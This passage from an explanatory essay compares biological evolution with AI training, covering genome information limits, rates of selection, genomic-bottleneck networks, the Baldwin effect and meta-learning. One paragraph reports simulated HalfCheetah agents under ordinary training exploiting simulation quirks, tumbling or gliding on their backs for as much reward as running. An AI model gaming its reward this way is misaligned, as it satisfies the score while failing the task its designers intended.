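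| Layer | Weights to learn | Bits left open | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 614,656 | 4.9 million | about 68 million |
| One shared 3 × 3 filter | 9 | 72 | about 1,060 |

The rule "use the same small filter everywhere" takes perhaps a few hundred bits to write down, yet it determines almost five million bits of information. The length of a prior's description therefore does not limit how much data it can save. The saving depends on whether the world has a regularity that matches the rule. Images have one, because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears.

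Without such a regularity, compression fails. Settling a million independent yes-or-no questions takes a million bits, whether those bits come from the genome or from experience. So the genome's small size is strong evidence against a large inborn store of unrelated facts, but only weak evidence against a powerful prior made of general rules. Patel's own suggestion is that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, which would be a prior made of general rules.

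### What the egg and the womb add

One objection to the calculation is that an animal inherits more than DNA. The genome works only inside an egg cell with the machinery to read it, and a mammal also needs a womb. A human nucleus in a chimpanzee's egg would probably not develop into a normal human. The genome's size leaves out this machinery, just as the size of a compressed file leaves out the program needed to open it.

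The reply is right that 0.8 gigabytes is not a strict limit on everything a parent passes on. Shuvaev and colleagues call the size of the genome only an approximate upper bound. Fostering deer mice also does not rule out influences from the egg or the womb, because it begins after birth.

It is much harder to see how these influences could hold a detailed wiring diagram. The mother's own genome directed the building of her eggs and womb, so much of their structure is not an independent source of information. Animals with very different brains also share much of the machinery for reading DNA, so the shared machinery cannot explain those differences. Selection could store a brain design outside the genome only if eggs varied in ways that affect wiring and that offspring reliably inherit. Closing the gap would take about 10^15 bits of such variation. More plausibly, the genome's rules depend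 on conditions in the egg and womb, much as the spider's building rules depend on the site.

### How fast selection can add information

The genome's capacity is only one limit, since natural selection also has to fill it with useful instructions. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Motoo Kimura (1961) estimated that selection had added about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since the start of the Cambrian period, which he put at 500 million years ago. This total covers all the improvements in the organisation of higher animals. He measured information by how unlikely a given genetic make-up is to arise by chance, and found that selection adds information at a rate proportional to the fitness a population loses while better variants replace worse ones.

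In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first derived in 1995 on how fast a species can gain genetic information. He counts only information that shows in the animal's body or behaviour. A species that goes from half blue and half brown eyes to all blue, for example, gains one bit. If each pair has *b* offspring, the long-term gain is less than about log₂(*b*/2) bits per generation. In a population of constant size, for example, an average of two offspring per pair survive to breed. If each pair has 16 offspring, selection keeps one in eight, which gives a limit of about three bits.

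The brain must share this gain with every other organ. Worden assumes, for illustration, that the nervous system gains a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations. This gives an approximate upper limit of ten million bits, or just over a megabyte, for the design of any animal's brain.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Across a random population, fitness has a spread on the order of √G. Each generation, the less fit half dies, which raises average fitness by about that much. Sexual reproduction then mixes the survivors' genes and restores the spread. The population therefore gains on the order of √G bits per generation, or about 10,000 for a genome of 10^8 bits.

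Worden replies that fitness does not add up in this way. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, and a neural circuit can fail if one type of cell connects to the wrong partner. He concludes that MacKay's result does not apply to any real species and that his own limit still holds.

Hledík and colleagues give good reason to doubt the second conclusion. They prove a more general bound:

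information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the size of the population and *C* measures how much individuals differ in fitness. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. This bound is looser than the limits of Kimura and Worden by a factor of *N*. The stricter limits hold when selection is strong enough to determine the outcome, which yields only about one bit per unit of *C*. Weak selection shifts the odds that a variant will spread and can yield up to *N* bits per unit of *C*.

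Their proof does not require fitness to be additive. In one simulation, each good variant multiplied fitness by 1.01, and weak selection on 1,000 positions maintained 88 bits at very little cost. Worden's objection still matters for circuits in which one fault disables the whole circuit, because selection on each part is then strong and the gain may fall far below the bound.

With an effective population of 10,000, *k* = 2 and *C* = 0.03, the bound allows 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think that much information is unlikely to have accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

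The dispute matters most for what evolution could have added to the human brain. Worden places the brain's rapid growth within the last two million years, or about 100,000 generations at 20 years each. Even one bit per generation for the brain would add only 100,000 bits. He infers that we share about 99 per cent of our brain's design with other primates and that language mostly reuses older abilities. At 600 bits per generation, the total would be 60 million bits, but that figure covers the whole body and depends on favourable assumptions.

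Even if a brain already had 20,000 word forms and 20,000 meanings, the genome would need about 257,000 bits to match them correctly into an inborn vocabulary. That is a tiny part of the genome's capacity but, by Worden's estimate, more than selection could have added in two million years. The looser bound would allow it in principle, but the same words would also have to stay in use for thousands of generations. A rule that makes words easier to learn would not depend on any particular language and could be far shorter.

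## Can a small genome-like code give an artificial network skills before training?

A short code can specify a very large network, but most networks with short codes are useless. Shuvaev and colleagues looked for codes that produce a skilled network before any training. In their setup, a large artificial network called the p-network, for phenotype (an organism's body and behaviour), does the task. A smaller one, the g-network, stands in for the genome and generates the p-network's weights.

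### How the algorithm works

Every neuron in the large network has a binary label that represents the molecular markers on a real neuron. In the network for recognising handwritten digits, each label is ten bits long. For a neuron that receives a pixel, five bits give the pixel's column and five give its row. The 800 neurons in the middle layer are numbered in binary. The small network takes the labels of two connected neurons, 20 bits in all, and outputs one number, the weight of their connection. Repeating this for every connected pair produces all the weights of the large network.

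Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The large network starts with random weights and trains briefly on the task. For digits, this means 10,000 images.
2. The small network learns to predict the large network's new weights from the labels. It has too few weights of its own to memorise them, so it can only capture patterns among them.
3. The small network generates a complete set of weights, which replace those the large network had learned.
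4. The large network trains again from this new starting point, and the cycle repeats. The digit experiment ran for 500 rounds.

A network trained in the ordinary way may have no short description, so compressing it once could destroy its skill. Repeating the cycle gradually moves the large network towards weights that do the task and that the small network can encode.

A large nine-layer network for classifying photographs could not learn at all when given weights from an untrained small network. The researchers therefore blended those weights with the large network's own learned weights. In round *n*, the large network's weights made up e^(−n/20) of the blend, and the small network's made up the rest. The large network's share was about 37 per cent after 20 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 100.

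The researchers express their goal as minimising a quantity J:

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

G is the code, which consists of the small network's weights. E₀(G) is the large network's error on its task after the code generates it and before any training. H(G) is the amount of information in the code, which the researchers approximate by counting the small network's weights. The factor γ sets how much extra error is acceptable in return for a shorter code. In practice, they fix the small network's size and look for the lowest error at that size instead of choosing a value for γ. The algorithm still reduces E₀ only indirectly, because the small network is trained to match weights rather than to do the task.

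### Skill before training

The digit network has 636,010 weights, and the largest code the researchers used for it has 1,973, which is 322 times fewer. The network this code generated classified 94 per cent of new images correctly without any training. A network with random weights started at 10 per cent, no better than guessing, and took about 20 passes through the training images to reach 98 per cent.

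The researchers then tried CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. Smaller codes gave worse results on both tasks, but even the smallest did far better than chance.

| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
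| Digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| Photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

To test whether the digit code helped merely by giving the weights a suitable range of values, the researchers kept the values it had generated but shuffled them among the connections. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent, so the skill depended on how the weights were arranged.

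The method also worked for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million weights played almost as well before practice as a trained one, at compressions of up to about 3,500-fold. This ratio is much higher than for digits or photographs, but training also had less to add, since several hundred games of ordinary training only doubled a random network's score.

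HalfCheetah is a simulated animal that has to run forward as fast as possible. Its network has only 6,092 weights, and the researchers report that it performed nearly at full level before training at 4.9-fold compression. Ordinary training often produced odd gaits, such as tumbling or gliding on the back, which can earn as much reward as running. Networks that started from the code learned only conventional gaits. The researchers suggest that compression discourages solutions that exploit quirks of the simulation.

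These ratios are still far below the roughly 600,000-fold compression that a human genome would need to list the brain's connections. Shuvaev and colleagues expect larger networks to compress further, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one bit to each label. The smallest possible code therefore grows very slowly with the size of the network, but a skilled brain could need a much longer one.

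### A head start without faster learning

In the photograph experiment, the researchers were surprised to find that the code did not make later learning faster. When they shifted the learning curves to line up at the same accuracy, the curves of the compressed networks matched that of a network with random initial weights. A network that began at 76 per cent improved from there just as an ordinary network does once it has reached 76 per cent, so the code saved only the training needed to get that far.

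By contrast, the shuffled digit network began at chance but learned markedly faster than a network with ordinary random weights. A suitable range of weights can therefore speed up learning without providing any initial skill. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that evolved networks likewise had no detectable advantage before training but learned about ten times faster.

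A code can also slow learning. The researchers used the digit code to set the initial weights of a network that then learned to recognise ten kinds of clothing from images in the same format. It learned somewhat more slowly than a network that started with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The researchers attribute this negative transfer to the simplicity of the two tasks, which a network can do without learning anything general about images.

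The compressed digit network's first-layer weights had looked promising for transfer because they resembled general edge detectors, whereas an ordinary network's looked more like individual digits. The failure on clothing shows that general-looking features do not guarantee useful transfer.

Natural selection could still favour a code that gives only a head start because, as Zador argued, competent young are more likely to survive. Shuvaev and colleagues simulated animals whose mistakes raised their risk of dying, and those with high innate performance replaced the others within several dozen generations. They note that this simple model does not explain why mammals are helpless for so long after birth.

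### When the code helps with a new task

Training on photographs transferred better than training on digits. When the new task was to recognise house numbers in street photographs, copying all the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, cut the training time from about 20 passes through the data to one. The code was 92 times smaller than those weights, but a network generated from it did equally well, so the code had kept whatever made the weights useful.

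The researchers then transferred only some of the layers and gave the others random weights. The network reached 50 per cent accuracy after about 3.2 passes when its first layer came from the code, compared with 4.8 when that layer was an exact copy from the trained network, so compression had improved the layer for the new task. Transferring only the last two layers from the code made learning slower than starting from random weights. The researchers conclude that the early layers contain features common to many images, while the last layers are specific to the original categories.

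HalfCheetah also adapted faster after compression. When gravity was 50 per cent stronger, the compressed network ran poorly at first but improved within several hundred attempts. A copy of the fully trained network took much longer because it had to unlearn odd gaits that did not work well in stronger gravity.

Both gains are over copied weights, so they are stronger evidence for compression than gains over random weights would be. But both new tasks had much in common with the old ones. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs share many visual features, and the cheetah kept the same body and goal.

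### Where the data went

Shuvaev and colleagues made their codes by training networks on the full training data. For digits, they ran 500 rounds of 10,000 images each, or five million image presentations. Ordinary training reached 98 per cent accuracy after about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million presentations. Making the code therefore took about four times as much training on the same images, and the resulting network was slightly less accurate. For photographs, they went through the whole training set ten times in each of 500 rounds, or 5,000 times in all.

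The data had therefore still been used, only earlier. The code can still reduce the total amount of training if many networks start from it, because it has to be made only once. In the digit experiment, each new network saves at most 1.2 million presentations, so at least five networks would have to use the code before the total fell.

Animals need a code of this kind because they have to grow a new brain in every generation. A developer can copy a trained network's weights and get 98 per cent accuracy instead of 94. For artificial systems, the code is worthwhile only if it does something that copying does not, such as improving transfer or saving storage. In a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory news release by Samuel Diamond, Shuvaev suggests that a phone could run a large language model by unpacking it from such a code one layer at a time. The experiments did not include a language model.

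A compact code might reduce the total amount of data needed if a learner searched only among the networks that the code can express. If each weight can take 256 values and ε and δ are both 0.05, the bound from the counting example implies that about 70 million examples would suffice for the full digit network and about 219,000 for the 322-fold code. The bound assumes that one of the candidate networks makes no errors, which is only roughly true here, and both figures are far above the 60,000 images that were enough in practice. Measuring this reduction would require training the code on a small part of the data, but Shuvaev and colleagues used all of it.

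The algorithm also differs from evolution because in every round the small network copies what the large one has just learned, whereas animals cannot write what they learn into their genes. The researchers acknowledge that this step is biologically unrealistic, but argue that the overall effect resembles natural selection, which can gradually build in behaviour that individuals at first had to learn. Their results show that short codes for some skills exist, but a search that uses selection instead of gradients might not find them.

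### Skills from the wiring alone

An earlier experiment put the skill into the architecture instead of the weights. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) gave every connection in a network the same weight, so the network's behaviour depended on its wiring and on how each neuron responded to its input. Their search started with very sparse networks and changed them by inserting neurons, adding connections or altering a neuron's response. It tested each network with six values of the shared weight between −2 and 2, and generally favoured networks that performed well on average with few connections.

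The table compares the best of these networks with standard ones on three simulated control tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Evolved wiring, random shared weight | Standard wiring, random shared weight | Evolved wiring, best shared weight | Evolved wiring, trained weights | Standard wiring, trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | 515 | 7 | 723 | 932 | 918 |
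| Walking on two legs | 51 | −107 | 261 | 332 | 347 |
| Driving a racing car | 375 | −85 | 608 | 893 | 906 |

The evolved wiring contained part of each skill, and training the weights could still bring the networks up to about the standard level. The driving result also depended partly on earlier learning, because a separate, already trained network turned the images into 16 numbers.

The networks failed when each connection had its own random weight. Gaier and Ha explain that the wiring encodes relationships between inputs, and that these relationships break down if the weights differ in sign. They had first tried to evolve networks that could cope with separate random weights. This once seemed to work, but a bug had given every connection the same random value, which led them to their method.

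On handwritten digits, the best evolved network averaged 82 per cent accuracy when all its connections shared one random weight, though accuracy varied widely with that weight's value. With the best value it reached about 92 per cent, as good as a simple classifier with thousands of trained weights. The search ran for 4,096 generations of 960 networks and tested them on 1,000 training images at a time. With only one such test per network, that is about 3.9 billion image presentations, roughly 800 times as many as Shuvaev and colleagues used to make their digit code.

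Later researchers did find skilled networks among separate random weights. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes a method that learns which connections to keep without changing their weights. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) improved the method and reached 82.7 per cent on the clothing images after removing about 81 per cent of the connections. However, it used 5,000 training images to choose whether to keep or remove each of some 334,000 connections, which is itself a form of learning. The choices also fit only one particular set of random weights, so they would be of little use to an animal whose development never produces exactly the same wiring twice.

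### Later inherited codes

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the genomic bottleneck to networks with memory. In one task, a network reads a stream of ones and zeros and has to report whether the last few digits contain an odd or even number of ones. Whenever the network reaches 98 per cent accuracy, the program adds another copy of the same module so the network can handle a longer sequence. A small network generates the links between modules.

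With 80 neurons per module, each link has 6,400 weights. Training these weights directly for sequences of up to 40 digits means adjusting more than 240,000 of them, whereas the small network hardly grows as the sequences get longer. Its links also withstood random disturbances better when the modules had fewer than 60 neurons. However, some small networks took a long time to start learning, depending on their initial weights. The paper measures efficiency as the difficulty of the task solved per trained weight, which does not show whether the network needed fewer examples.

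Other researchers pass on parts of a trained network without compressing them into a generator. *Learngene* (2023) selects layers from a trained "ancestor" and adds layers with random weights to make descendants, which need fewer training examples than networks without the inherited layers. *Genes in Intelligent Agents* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method for simulated agents that had to cross obstacles. Newborn agents that inherited two of their six layers moved towards the finish line without training. They also learned faster than agents starting from scratch, including on four kinds of terrain that their ancestors had never encountered.

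The last two layers were the useful ones in these agents, but in the photograph network the last two had slowed learning on house numbers. This is probably because the agents had the same body and movements on every terrain, while house numbers required new categories. The inherited layers saved each agent at least 100 rounds of practice on the original terrains. Producing them took 250,000 rounds (100 generations of 50 agents, each practising for 50 rounds). At 100 rounds saved per agent, 2,500 later agents would have to inherit the layers to make up for those rounds.

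Developers who need many versions of a model can similarly reuse one pretraining run for all of them. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-based Pre-training*, train a model whose weights are all built from a small set of shared templates. To start a model with a different number or width of layers, they keep the templates and learn only how to combine them, which takes a few hundred training steps on limited data. The new models then learn faster and perform better than models started by other methods, on tasks including image classification and control of simulated bodies. The templates still come from a full pretraining run, so only the models made after the first need less training.

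## Does an evolved starting point make later learning faster?

Shuvaev and colleagues' photograph code gave networks a head start but did not make them learn faster. An outer loop can instead score each individual on how well it performs after learning. Selection then favours starting points that allow fast learning, even if the individual can do nothing useful before it learns.

Animals cannot pass on what they learn through their genes, but learning can still affect which genes spread. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and biologists now call it the Baldwin effect. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* divides it into two parts. First, an animal with an incomplete instinct can survive by learning the rest. Second, because learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes, selection gradually replaces the learned part with an inborn one if the environment stays the same.

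### A needle in a haystack

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates a deliberately extreme case. An organism's brain has 20 possible connections, each with its own gene. The gene sets the connection correctly, sets it incorrectly, or leaves it open for the organism to set by learning. Only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible combinations is useful. Having 19 connections right is worth no more than having none right, so without learning, evolution can do little better than try combinations at random.

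Turney gives the settings. There are 1,000 individuals, and each gene starts with a 25 per cent chance of being right, 25 per cent of being wrong and 50 per cent of being open. An individual gets up to 1,000 guesses. Each guess sets all its open connections at random, and it stops if it finds the good combination. If it succeeds after *i* guesses, its fitness is:

F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − *i*) / 1,000

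An individual born with every connection right has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds the combination has a fitness of 1. Fitter individuals are more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherit a mixture of the parents' genes, including the open ones, but nothing the parents learned.

A single wrong gene makes success impossible, and only about three of the first thousand individuals have none (0.75^20 is about 0.003). On average, about 13 of their genes are open, so roughly one guess in 10,000 succeeds. Adding up the chances for every possible set of genes gives a 43 per cent probability that at least one member of the first generation learns the combination. In a population of the same size with no open genes and equal numbers of right and wrong ones on average, the combination would turn up by chance about once in 1,000 generations.

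The formula also gives the average fitness of an individual whose genes are all either right or open:

| Open genes | Chance that one guess succeeds | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | no guess needed | 20 |

Each open gene that becomes right doubles the chance that a guess succeeds. Fitness therefore rises gradually, whereas without learning it would stay at 1 until all 20 genes were right. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

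In *Cooperation as well as learning*, Houghton (2024) reports that the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, leaving about 55 per cent of genes right and 45 per cent open. An average individual then has nine open genes and needs about 512 guesses, while a learner with all 20 open would need about a million. The evolved starting point therefore makes learning about 2,000 times faster, although the individual still cannot do the task at birth.

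### Why some genes stay open

Hinton and Nowlan explain that selection hardly favours settling the last few genes, because learning can find the right values in a few guesses. In the table, settling the last five raises fitness by only 3 per cent. Their explanation does not account for as many as nine genes staying open, since settling four of those nine would raise average fitness from 11.6 to 19.4.

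Part of the answer is that the original run lasted only 50 generations. Turney describes a later run of 500 generations in which open genes became rarer but never disappeared, because random mutation kept producing them. Chance can also preserve them without mutation. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) reports a run with the original settings in which every individual had the open version of one gene by generation 91. The right version no longer existed, so selection could not bring it back.

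Houghton found a similar effect when he replaced learning with cooperation, because anything that makes up for a missing gene also weakens selection for it. His individuals worked in groups of four, and a group succeeded if, for each gene, at least one member had the right version. The average number of right genes rose quickly to 16 out of 20 and then much more slowly, because groups at that level already succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

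### How much the learning contributed

Hinton and Nowlan argued that one learning trial could help the search almost as much as producing a new organism, and reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, dispute both points. When they ran populations of 1,000 non-learners that started with half the genes right, the good combination took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. A thousand learners with a thousand guesses each can make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are combinations. Evolution took about as long with 100,000 non-learners as with 1,000 learners, so by this measure an extra organism is worth about ten guesses. Learning may still be the more efficient way to search, since a guess usually takes far less than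 a tenth of the resources an animal needs to produce another animal.

Fontanari and Santos later gave stronger evidence for part of the original claim. They measured how often every individual ended up with all 20 genes right, which the 1987 runs had not shown. With the original starting mixture, this happened in about 17 per cent of runs with learning, after roughly 2,000 generations on average. Without learning, they estimate it would happen about once in ten million runs. The size of this advantage depends on the starting mixture. When non-learners began with half their genes right, they also succeeded in about 17 per cent of runs.

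Selection can favour genes that make a task quick to learn. This part of the result is less disputed and matters more for sample efficiency. However, all of this work is in simulation, and Santos and colleagues note that biologists still lack convincing evidence of the complete Baldwin effect in nature.

### Searching for initial weights

The modern counterpart in machine learning is meta-learning, or learning to learn. An outer loop sets a network's initial weights, an inner loop trains the network from them, and the outer loop then adjusts the initial weights based on how the training went.

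A starting point can help with many tasks without solving them. Suppose each task is to reach a target number between 90 and 110, and each practice step moves the learner by one. A learner that starts at 0 needs 90 to 110 steps. One that starts at 100 doesn't know the target either, but it needs at most ten steps because every possible target is close.

The best-known method, MAML (2017), uses gradients in both loops. It trains a network for a few steps on one task and calculates how a small change in the initial weights would have altered the final error. It then adjusts the initial weights to reduce that error and repeats this over many tasks. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) used mutation and selection for the outer loop instead, and also produced networks that could learn from a few examples. MAML needed less data in simple cases, but the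 evolutionary method was more general because it did not have to trace gradients back through the whole course of learning, so the inner loop could be almost any length. Today developers more often get a reusable starting point by pretraining one large model.

### Networks that learned faster but started no better

The neuroscientists Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez ran a similar search in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025). They briefly trained each network in a generation by gradient descent, then scored it. The three best networks became parents, but their offspring inherited the parents' weights from before training, with small random changes, so selection could spread only the potential to learn, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

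One task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary gradient descent and ordinary evolution, which selects networks for their performance without training, both produced networks that lasted all 1,000. After 2,000 generations, the networks selected for learning lasted only about 5 steps, compared with about 7 for untrained networks. Yet they chose the same direction, left or right, as the successful networks more often than chance.

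The speed-up appeared in the second task, where a network learns which attributes belong to which things, for example that a canary can fly and sing. A network with ordinary random weights needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target. A network evolved over 4,000 generations of selection needed 148. As in the pole task, the evolved networks had shown no improvement during the search.

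eLife published *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* in 2026, unrevised and with two critical reviews. One reviewer called the computational framework incomplete and asked for a comparison that would show how much selection contributed. The lack of one is a serious gap, because mutation alone could account for some of the speed-up. The initial weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and every generation added random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations without selection, these changes would accumulate to a standard deviation of about 0.63 (0.01 × √4,000), several times the original range. Shuvaev and colleagues had already shown with a shuffled network that a different range of weights can speed up learning on its own. A control with the same mutations but randomly chosen parents would separate the effect of selection from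 that of mutation.

The same reviewer objected that the networks evolved on a single task, whereas natural selection prepares an animal for many. The tenfold speed-up was measured on the same data that every ancestor had trained on, so it does not show that the networks would learn anything new faster.

The second reviewer suspected that the results depended heavily on the settings. Each network failed the task after 100 training passes during the search, but the final networks passed it after only 48 more. The reviewer also considered the method a rediscovery, citing Fernando and colleagues and a 2020 version of MAML with an evolutionary outer loop. Midler and Pan Vazquez had claimed that earlier models, including Hinton and Nowlan's, passed learned weights to offspring. The reviewer rightly questioned this, because offspring in Hinton and Nowlan's model inherit open genes as open, whatever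 their parents learned.

### A neutral test for nativism and empiricism

Philosophers have long debated whether people are born with a good deal of specific knowledge or structure, as nativists think, or acquire most of it from experience through general learning methods, as empiricists think. Daniel Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, argues that the success of ordinary neural networks cannot settle this debate, because engineers start them from random weights and train them on huge amounts of data, which already assumes an empiricist design.

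He proposes to let an outer loop choose both the initial weights and the learning algorithm. His example is a species of bird whose young face a series of predators. Whenever a bird fails to identify one, it has a chance ε of dying. If *f*ₙ is its chance of failing at the *n*th encounter, its chance S of surviving childhood is given by:

ln S = Σ ln(1 − ε*f*ₙ)

The sum runs over every encounter, so it includes early mistakes as well as the bird's final skill. Suppose ε is 0.02 and two birds become equally skilled, one after 20 failures and the other after 100. The first has a 67 per cent chance of surviving, and the second has a 13 per cent chance. Grimmer shows that this measure of fitness has the same form as the objective of MAML++, a 2019 refinement of MAML that scores performance throughout training instead of only at the end.

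In Grimmer's example, each generation of birds meets different predators, so inheriting a list of predators would not be useful. A bird could instead inherit ways to detect edges or separate an animal from its background, which would be a nativist solution, or a better general learning rule, which would be an empiricist one. The simulated environment would determine which solution, or mixture of the two, selection favours. Grimmer notes that even a general learning rule can be general only over some set of tasks, because of the no-free-lunch theorem.

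So far this is a mathematical framework without experimental results. The environment that researchers design could also bias the test, since predators that never changed would favour inborn recognition and constantly changing ones would favour learning. The form of the simulated genome could bias it too, because if every initial weight had its own gene, evolution could store far more specific knowledge than a real genome allows.

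### Evolution without a stated objective

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute also removed the score. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* simulates populations of more than 60,000 agents, each controlled by its own small network. The agents have no reward function. They need water, energy and a material called biomass to survive, and an agent that collects enough can produce a child with a slightly mutated copy of its weights.

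On a map with a beach, agents without a sense of direction often wandered inland, could not find their way back to water and died. Their biomass stayed on land, and in one run this starved the whole population. Agents with a built-in compass evolved to walk inland, collect the biomass and return. They did so in every run on maps of at least 256 × 256 squares, but less reliably on smaller maps, where populations were more likely to die out.

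The networks in the study led by Aaron Walsman have no memory, and their weights never change during an agent's life. All their skill is innate, so the experiment cannot show whether evolution makes later learning faster. It does show that useful inborn behaviour can evolve without a stated goal, although the researchers still wrote the rules for survival and reproduction. Walsman says in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that the work is not meant to provide a new way to engineer AI systems in the near term.

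### What the outer loop costs

The break-even calculation for the digit code applies to evolutionary searches too. The experience an outer loop uses is the number of generations, times the number of individuals in each, times the experience of each one. The search reduces the overall amount only if

number of later learners × experience saved by each > experience used in the outer loop

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, 50 generations of 1,000 individuals made at most 50 million guesses. On the attribute task, Midler and Pan Vazquez trained 100 networks for 100 passes in each of 4,000 generations, or 40 million passes in all.

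| Search | Experience used | Saved by each later learner | Learners needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Nowlan | up to 50 million guesses | about 1.05 million guesses | 48 |
| Midler and Pan Vazquez | 40 million passes | about 1,450 passes | about 27,600 |

Developers can copy a trained network, so evolving a starting point is hard to justify for a single task. An evolved starting point is more useful when each later learner has a different but related task, because a network trained on one task would not be enough for the others.

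Experience is also much easier to collect in simulation than with physical robots. If 60,000 of the Kempner agents were alive at every step of a two-million-step run, they would take 120 billion actions. The largest runs took only about ten hours on one graphics processor. Having physical robots take that many actions would be far too expensive, so an outer loop makes most sense where a fast simulation closely matches the real task.

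Grimmer makes a similar estimate for human language. At 20,000 words a day, a single line of descent would have heard about 730 billion words over 100,000 years, which he notes is comparable to the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. But selection acts on a whole population, so the total should include everyone's experience. With 10,000 people alive at a time, the total is 7.3 quadrillion words, roughly 100 to 1,000 times the text that frontier models train on.

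Evolution can have kept very little of this. At 20 years per generation, 100,000 years is 5,000 generations. The generous limit of 600 bits per generation, derived earlier from Hledík and colleagues' bound, allows three million bits for the whole body, or one bit for every 2.4 billion words heard. A language model adjusts its weights throughout training, whereas selection depends mostly on who survived and had children. The words these ancestors heard are therefore not equivalent to a language model's training data, even where the totals are similar.

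### When the environment changes

A starting point that saves practice in a stable environment can be harmful in a new one. Suppose the good combination in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation changes at one of its 20 connections. An average evolved individual has nine open genes, so there is a 9 in 20 chance that the change affects one of them and the individual still needs about 512 guesses. Otherwise, a fixed gene that used to be right is now wrong, and learning cannot correct it. A learner with all 20 genes open can always find the good combination eventually, but it needs about a million guesses both before and after the change.

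If some members of the population still have the open version of the affected gene, they can learn the new combination, and selection can start again from them. A population in which every gene had become fixed would have to wait for a suitable mutation.

Poorly suited initial weights do less harm, because training can change them. In the example with target numbers, if the targets move to around −100, a learner that starts at 100 needs about 200 steps, twice as many as one that starts at 0. The digit code also slowed learning on images of clothing, but by less.

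Turney argues from the Baldwin effect that a search should begin with a weak prior and strengthen it gradually. A strong prior makes learning less sensitive to errors in the data, but a designer seldom knows at the start whether the prior is correct. Related tasks help show which assumptions are safe to build in. For example, Grimmer's birds meet new predators in every generation, but all the predators have edges and stand out from a background.

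## Did evolution give the brain its weights, its architecture or its goals?

An outer loop such as evolution can adjust almost anything about a learner, including its initial weights, its architecture, its learning rule and the reward function that defines success. Researchers who compare evolution with AI training disagree about which of these evolution mainly shaped. The answer affects how much data engineers could save, because each kind of inheritance replaces a different kind of experience.

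### Evolution as pretraining

A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth. In *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, told Patel that the zebra cannot have learned this by reinforcement. He concluded that evolution must encode the weights of a brain in DNA, though he had no idea how. Patel objected that the genome is too small to hold a value for every synapse. Karpathy agreed and said that the genome must hold a drastically compressed description, along with algorithms that do some of the learning during life.

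Karpathy's view is narrower than the claim that evolution is pretraining. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it has a similar purpose. Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate internet text, which gives it enough knowledge and ability for reinforcement learning to work. Patel objected that evolution seems to supply an algorithm for finding knowledge, but hardly any of the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining produces two separate things, a store of facts and general problem-solving circuits, and that models might do better with fewer facts.

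The size of the genome does not settle whether animals inherit useful weights, since Shuvaev and colleagues' short code made a network skilled before any training. One reviewer of *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* thought it fairly implausible that evolution would pass a complete set of weights from parent to offspring, but a genome could contain rules for generating weights instead of storing each one. To find out whether genomes do this, biologists have to look at what young brains can do.

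Karpathy also believes that much of what looks like learning in animals is maturation. If he is right, inherited connections may keep forming long after birth, and a newborn that lacks an ability may not have to learn it.

### Evolution as a search over designs

Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, rejects the comparison with pretraining. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, a post in his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that he last revised in January 2026, he compares most of the brain to a network with random initial weights. He says a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than random outputs would.

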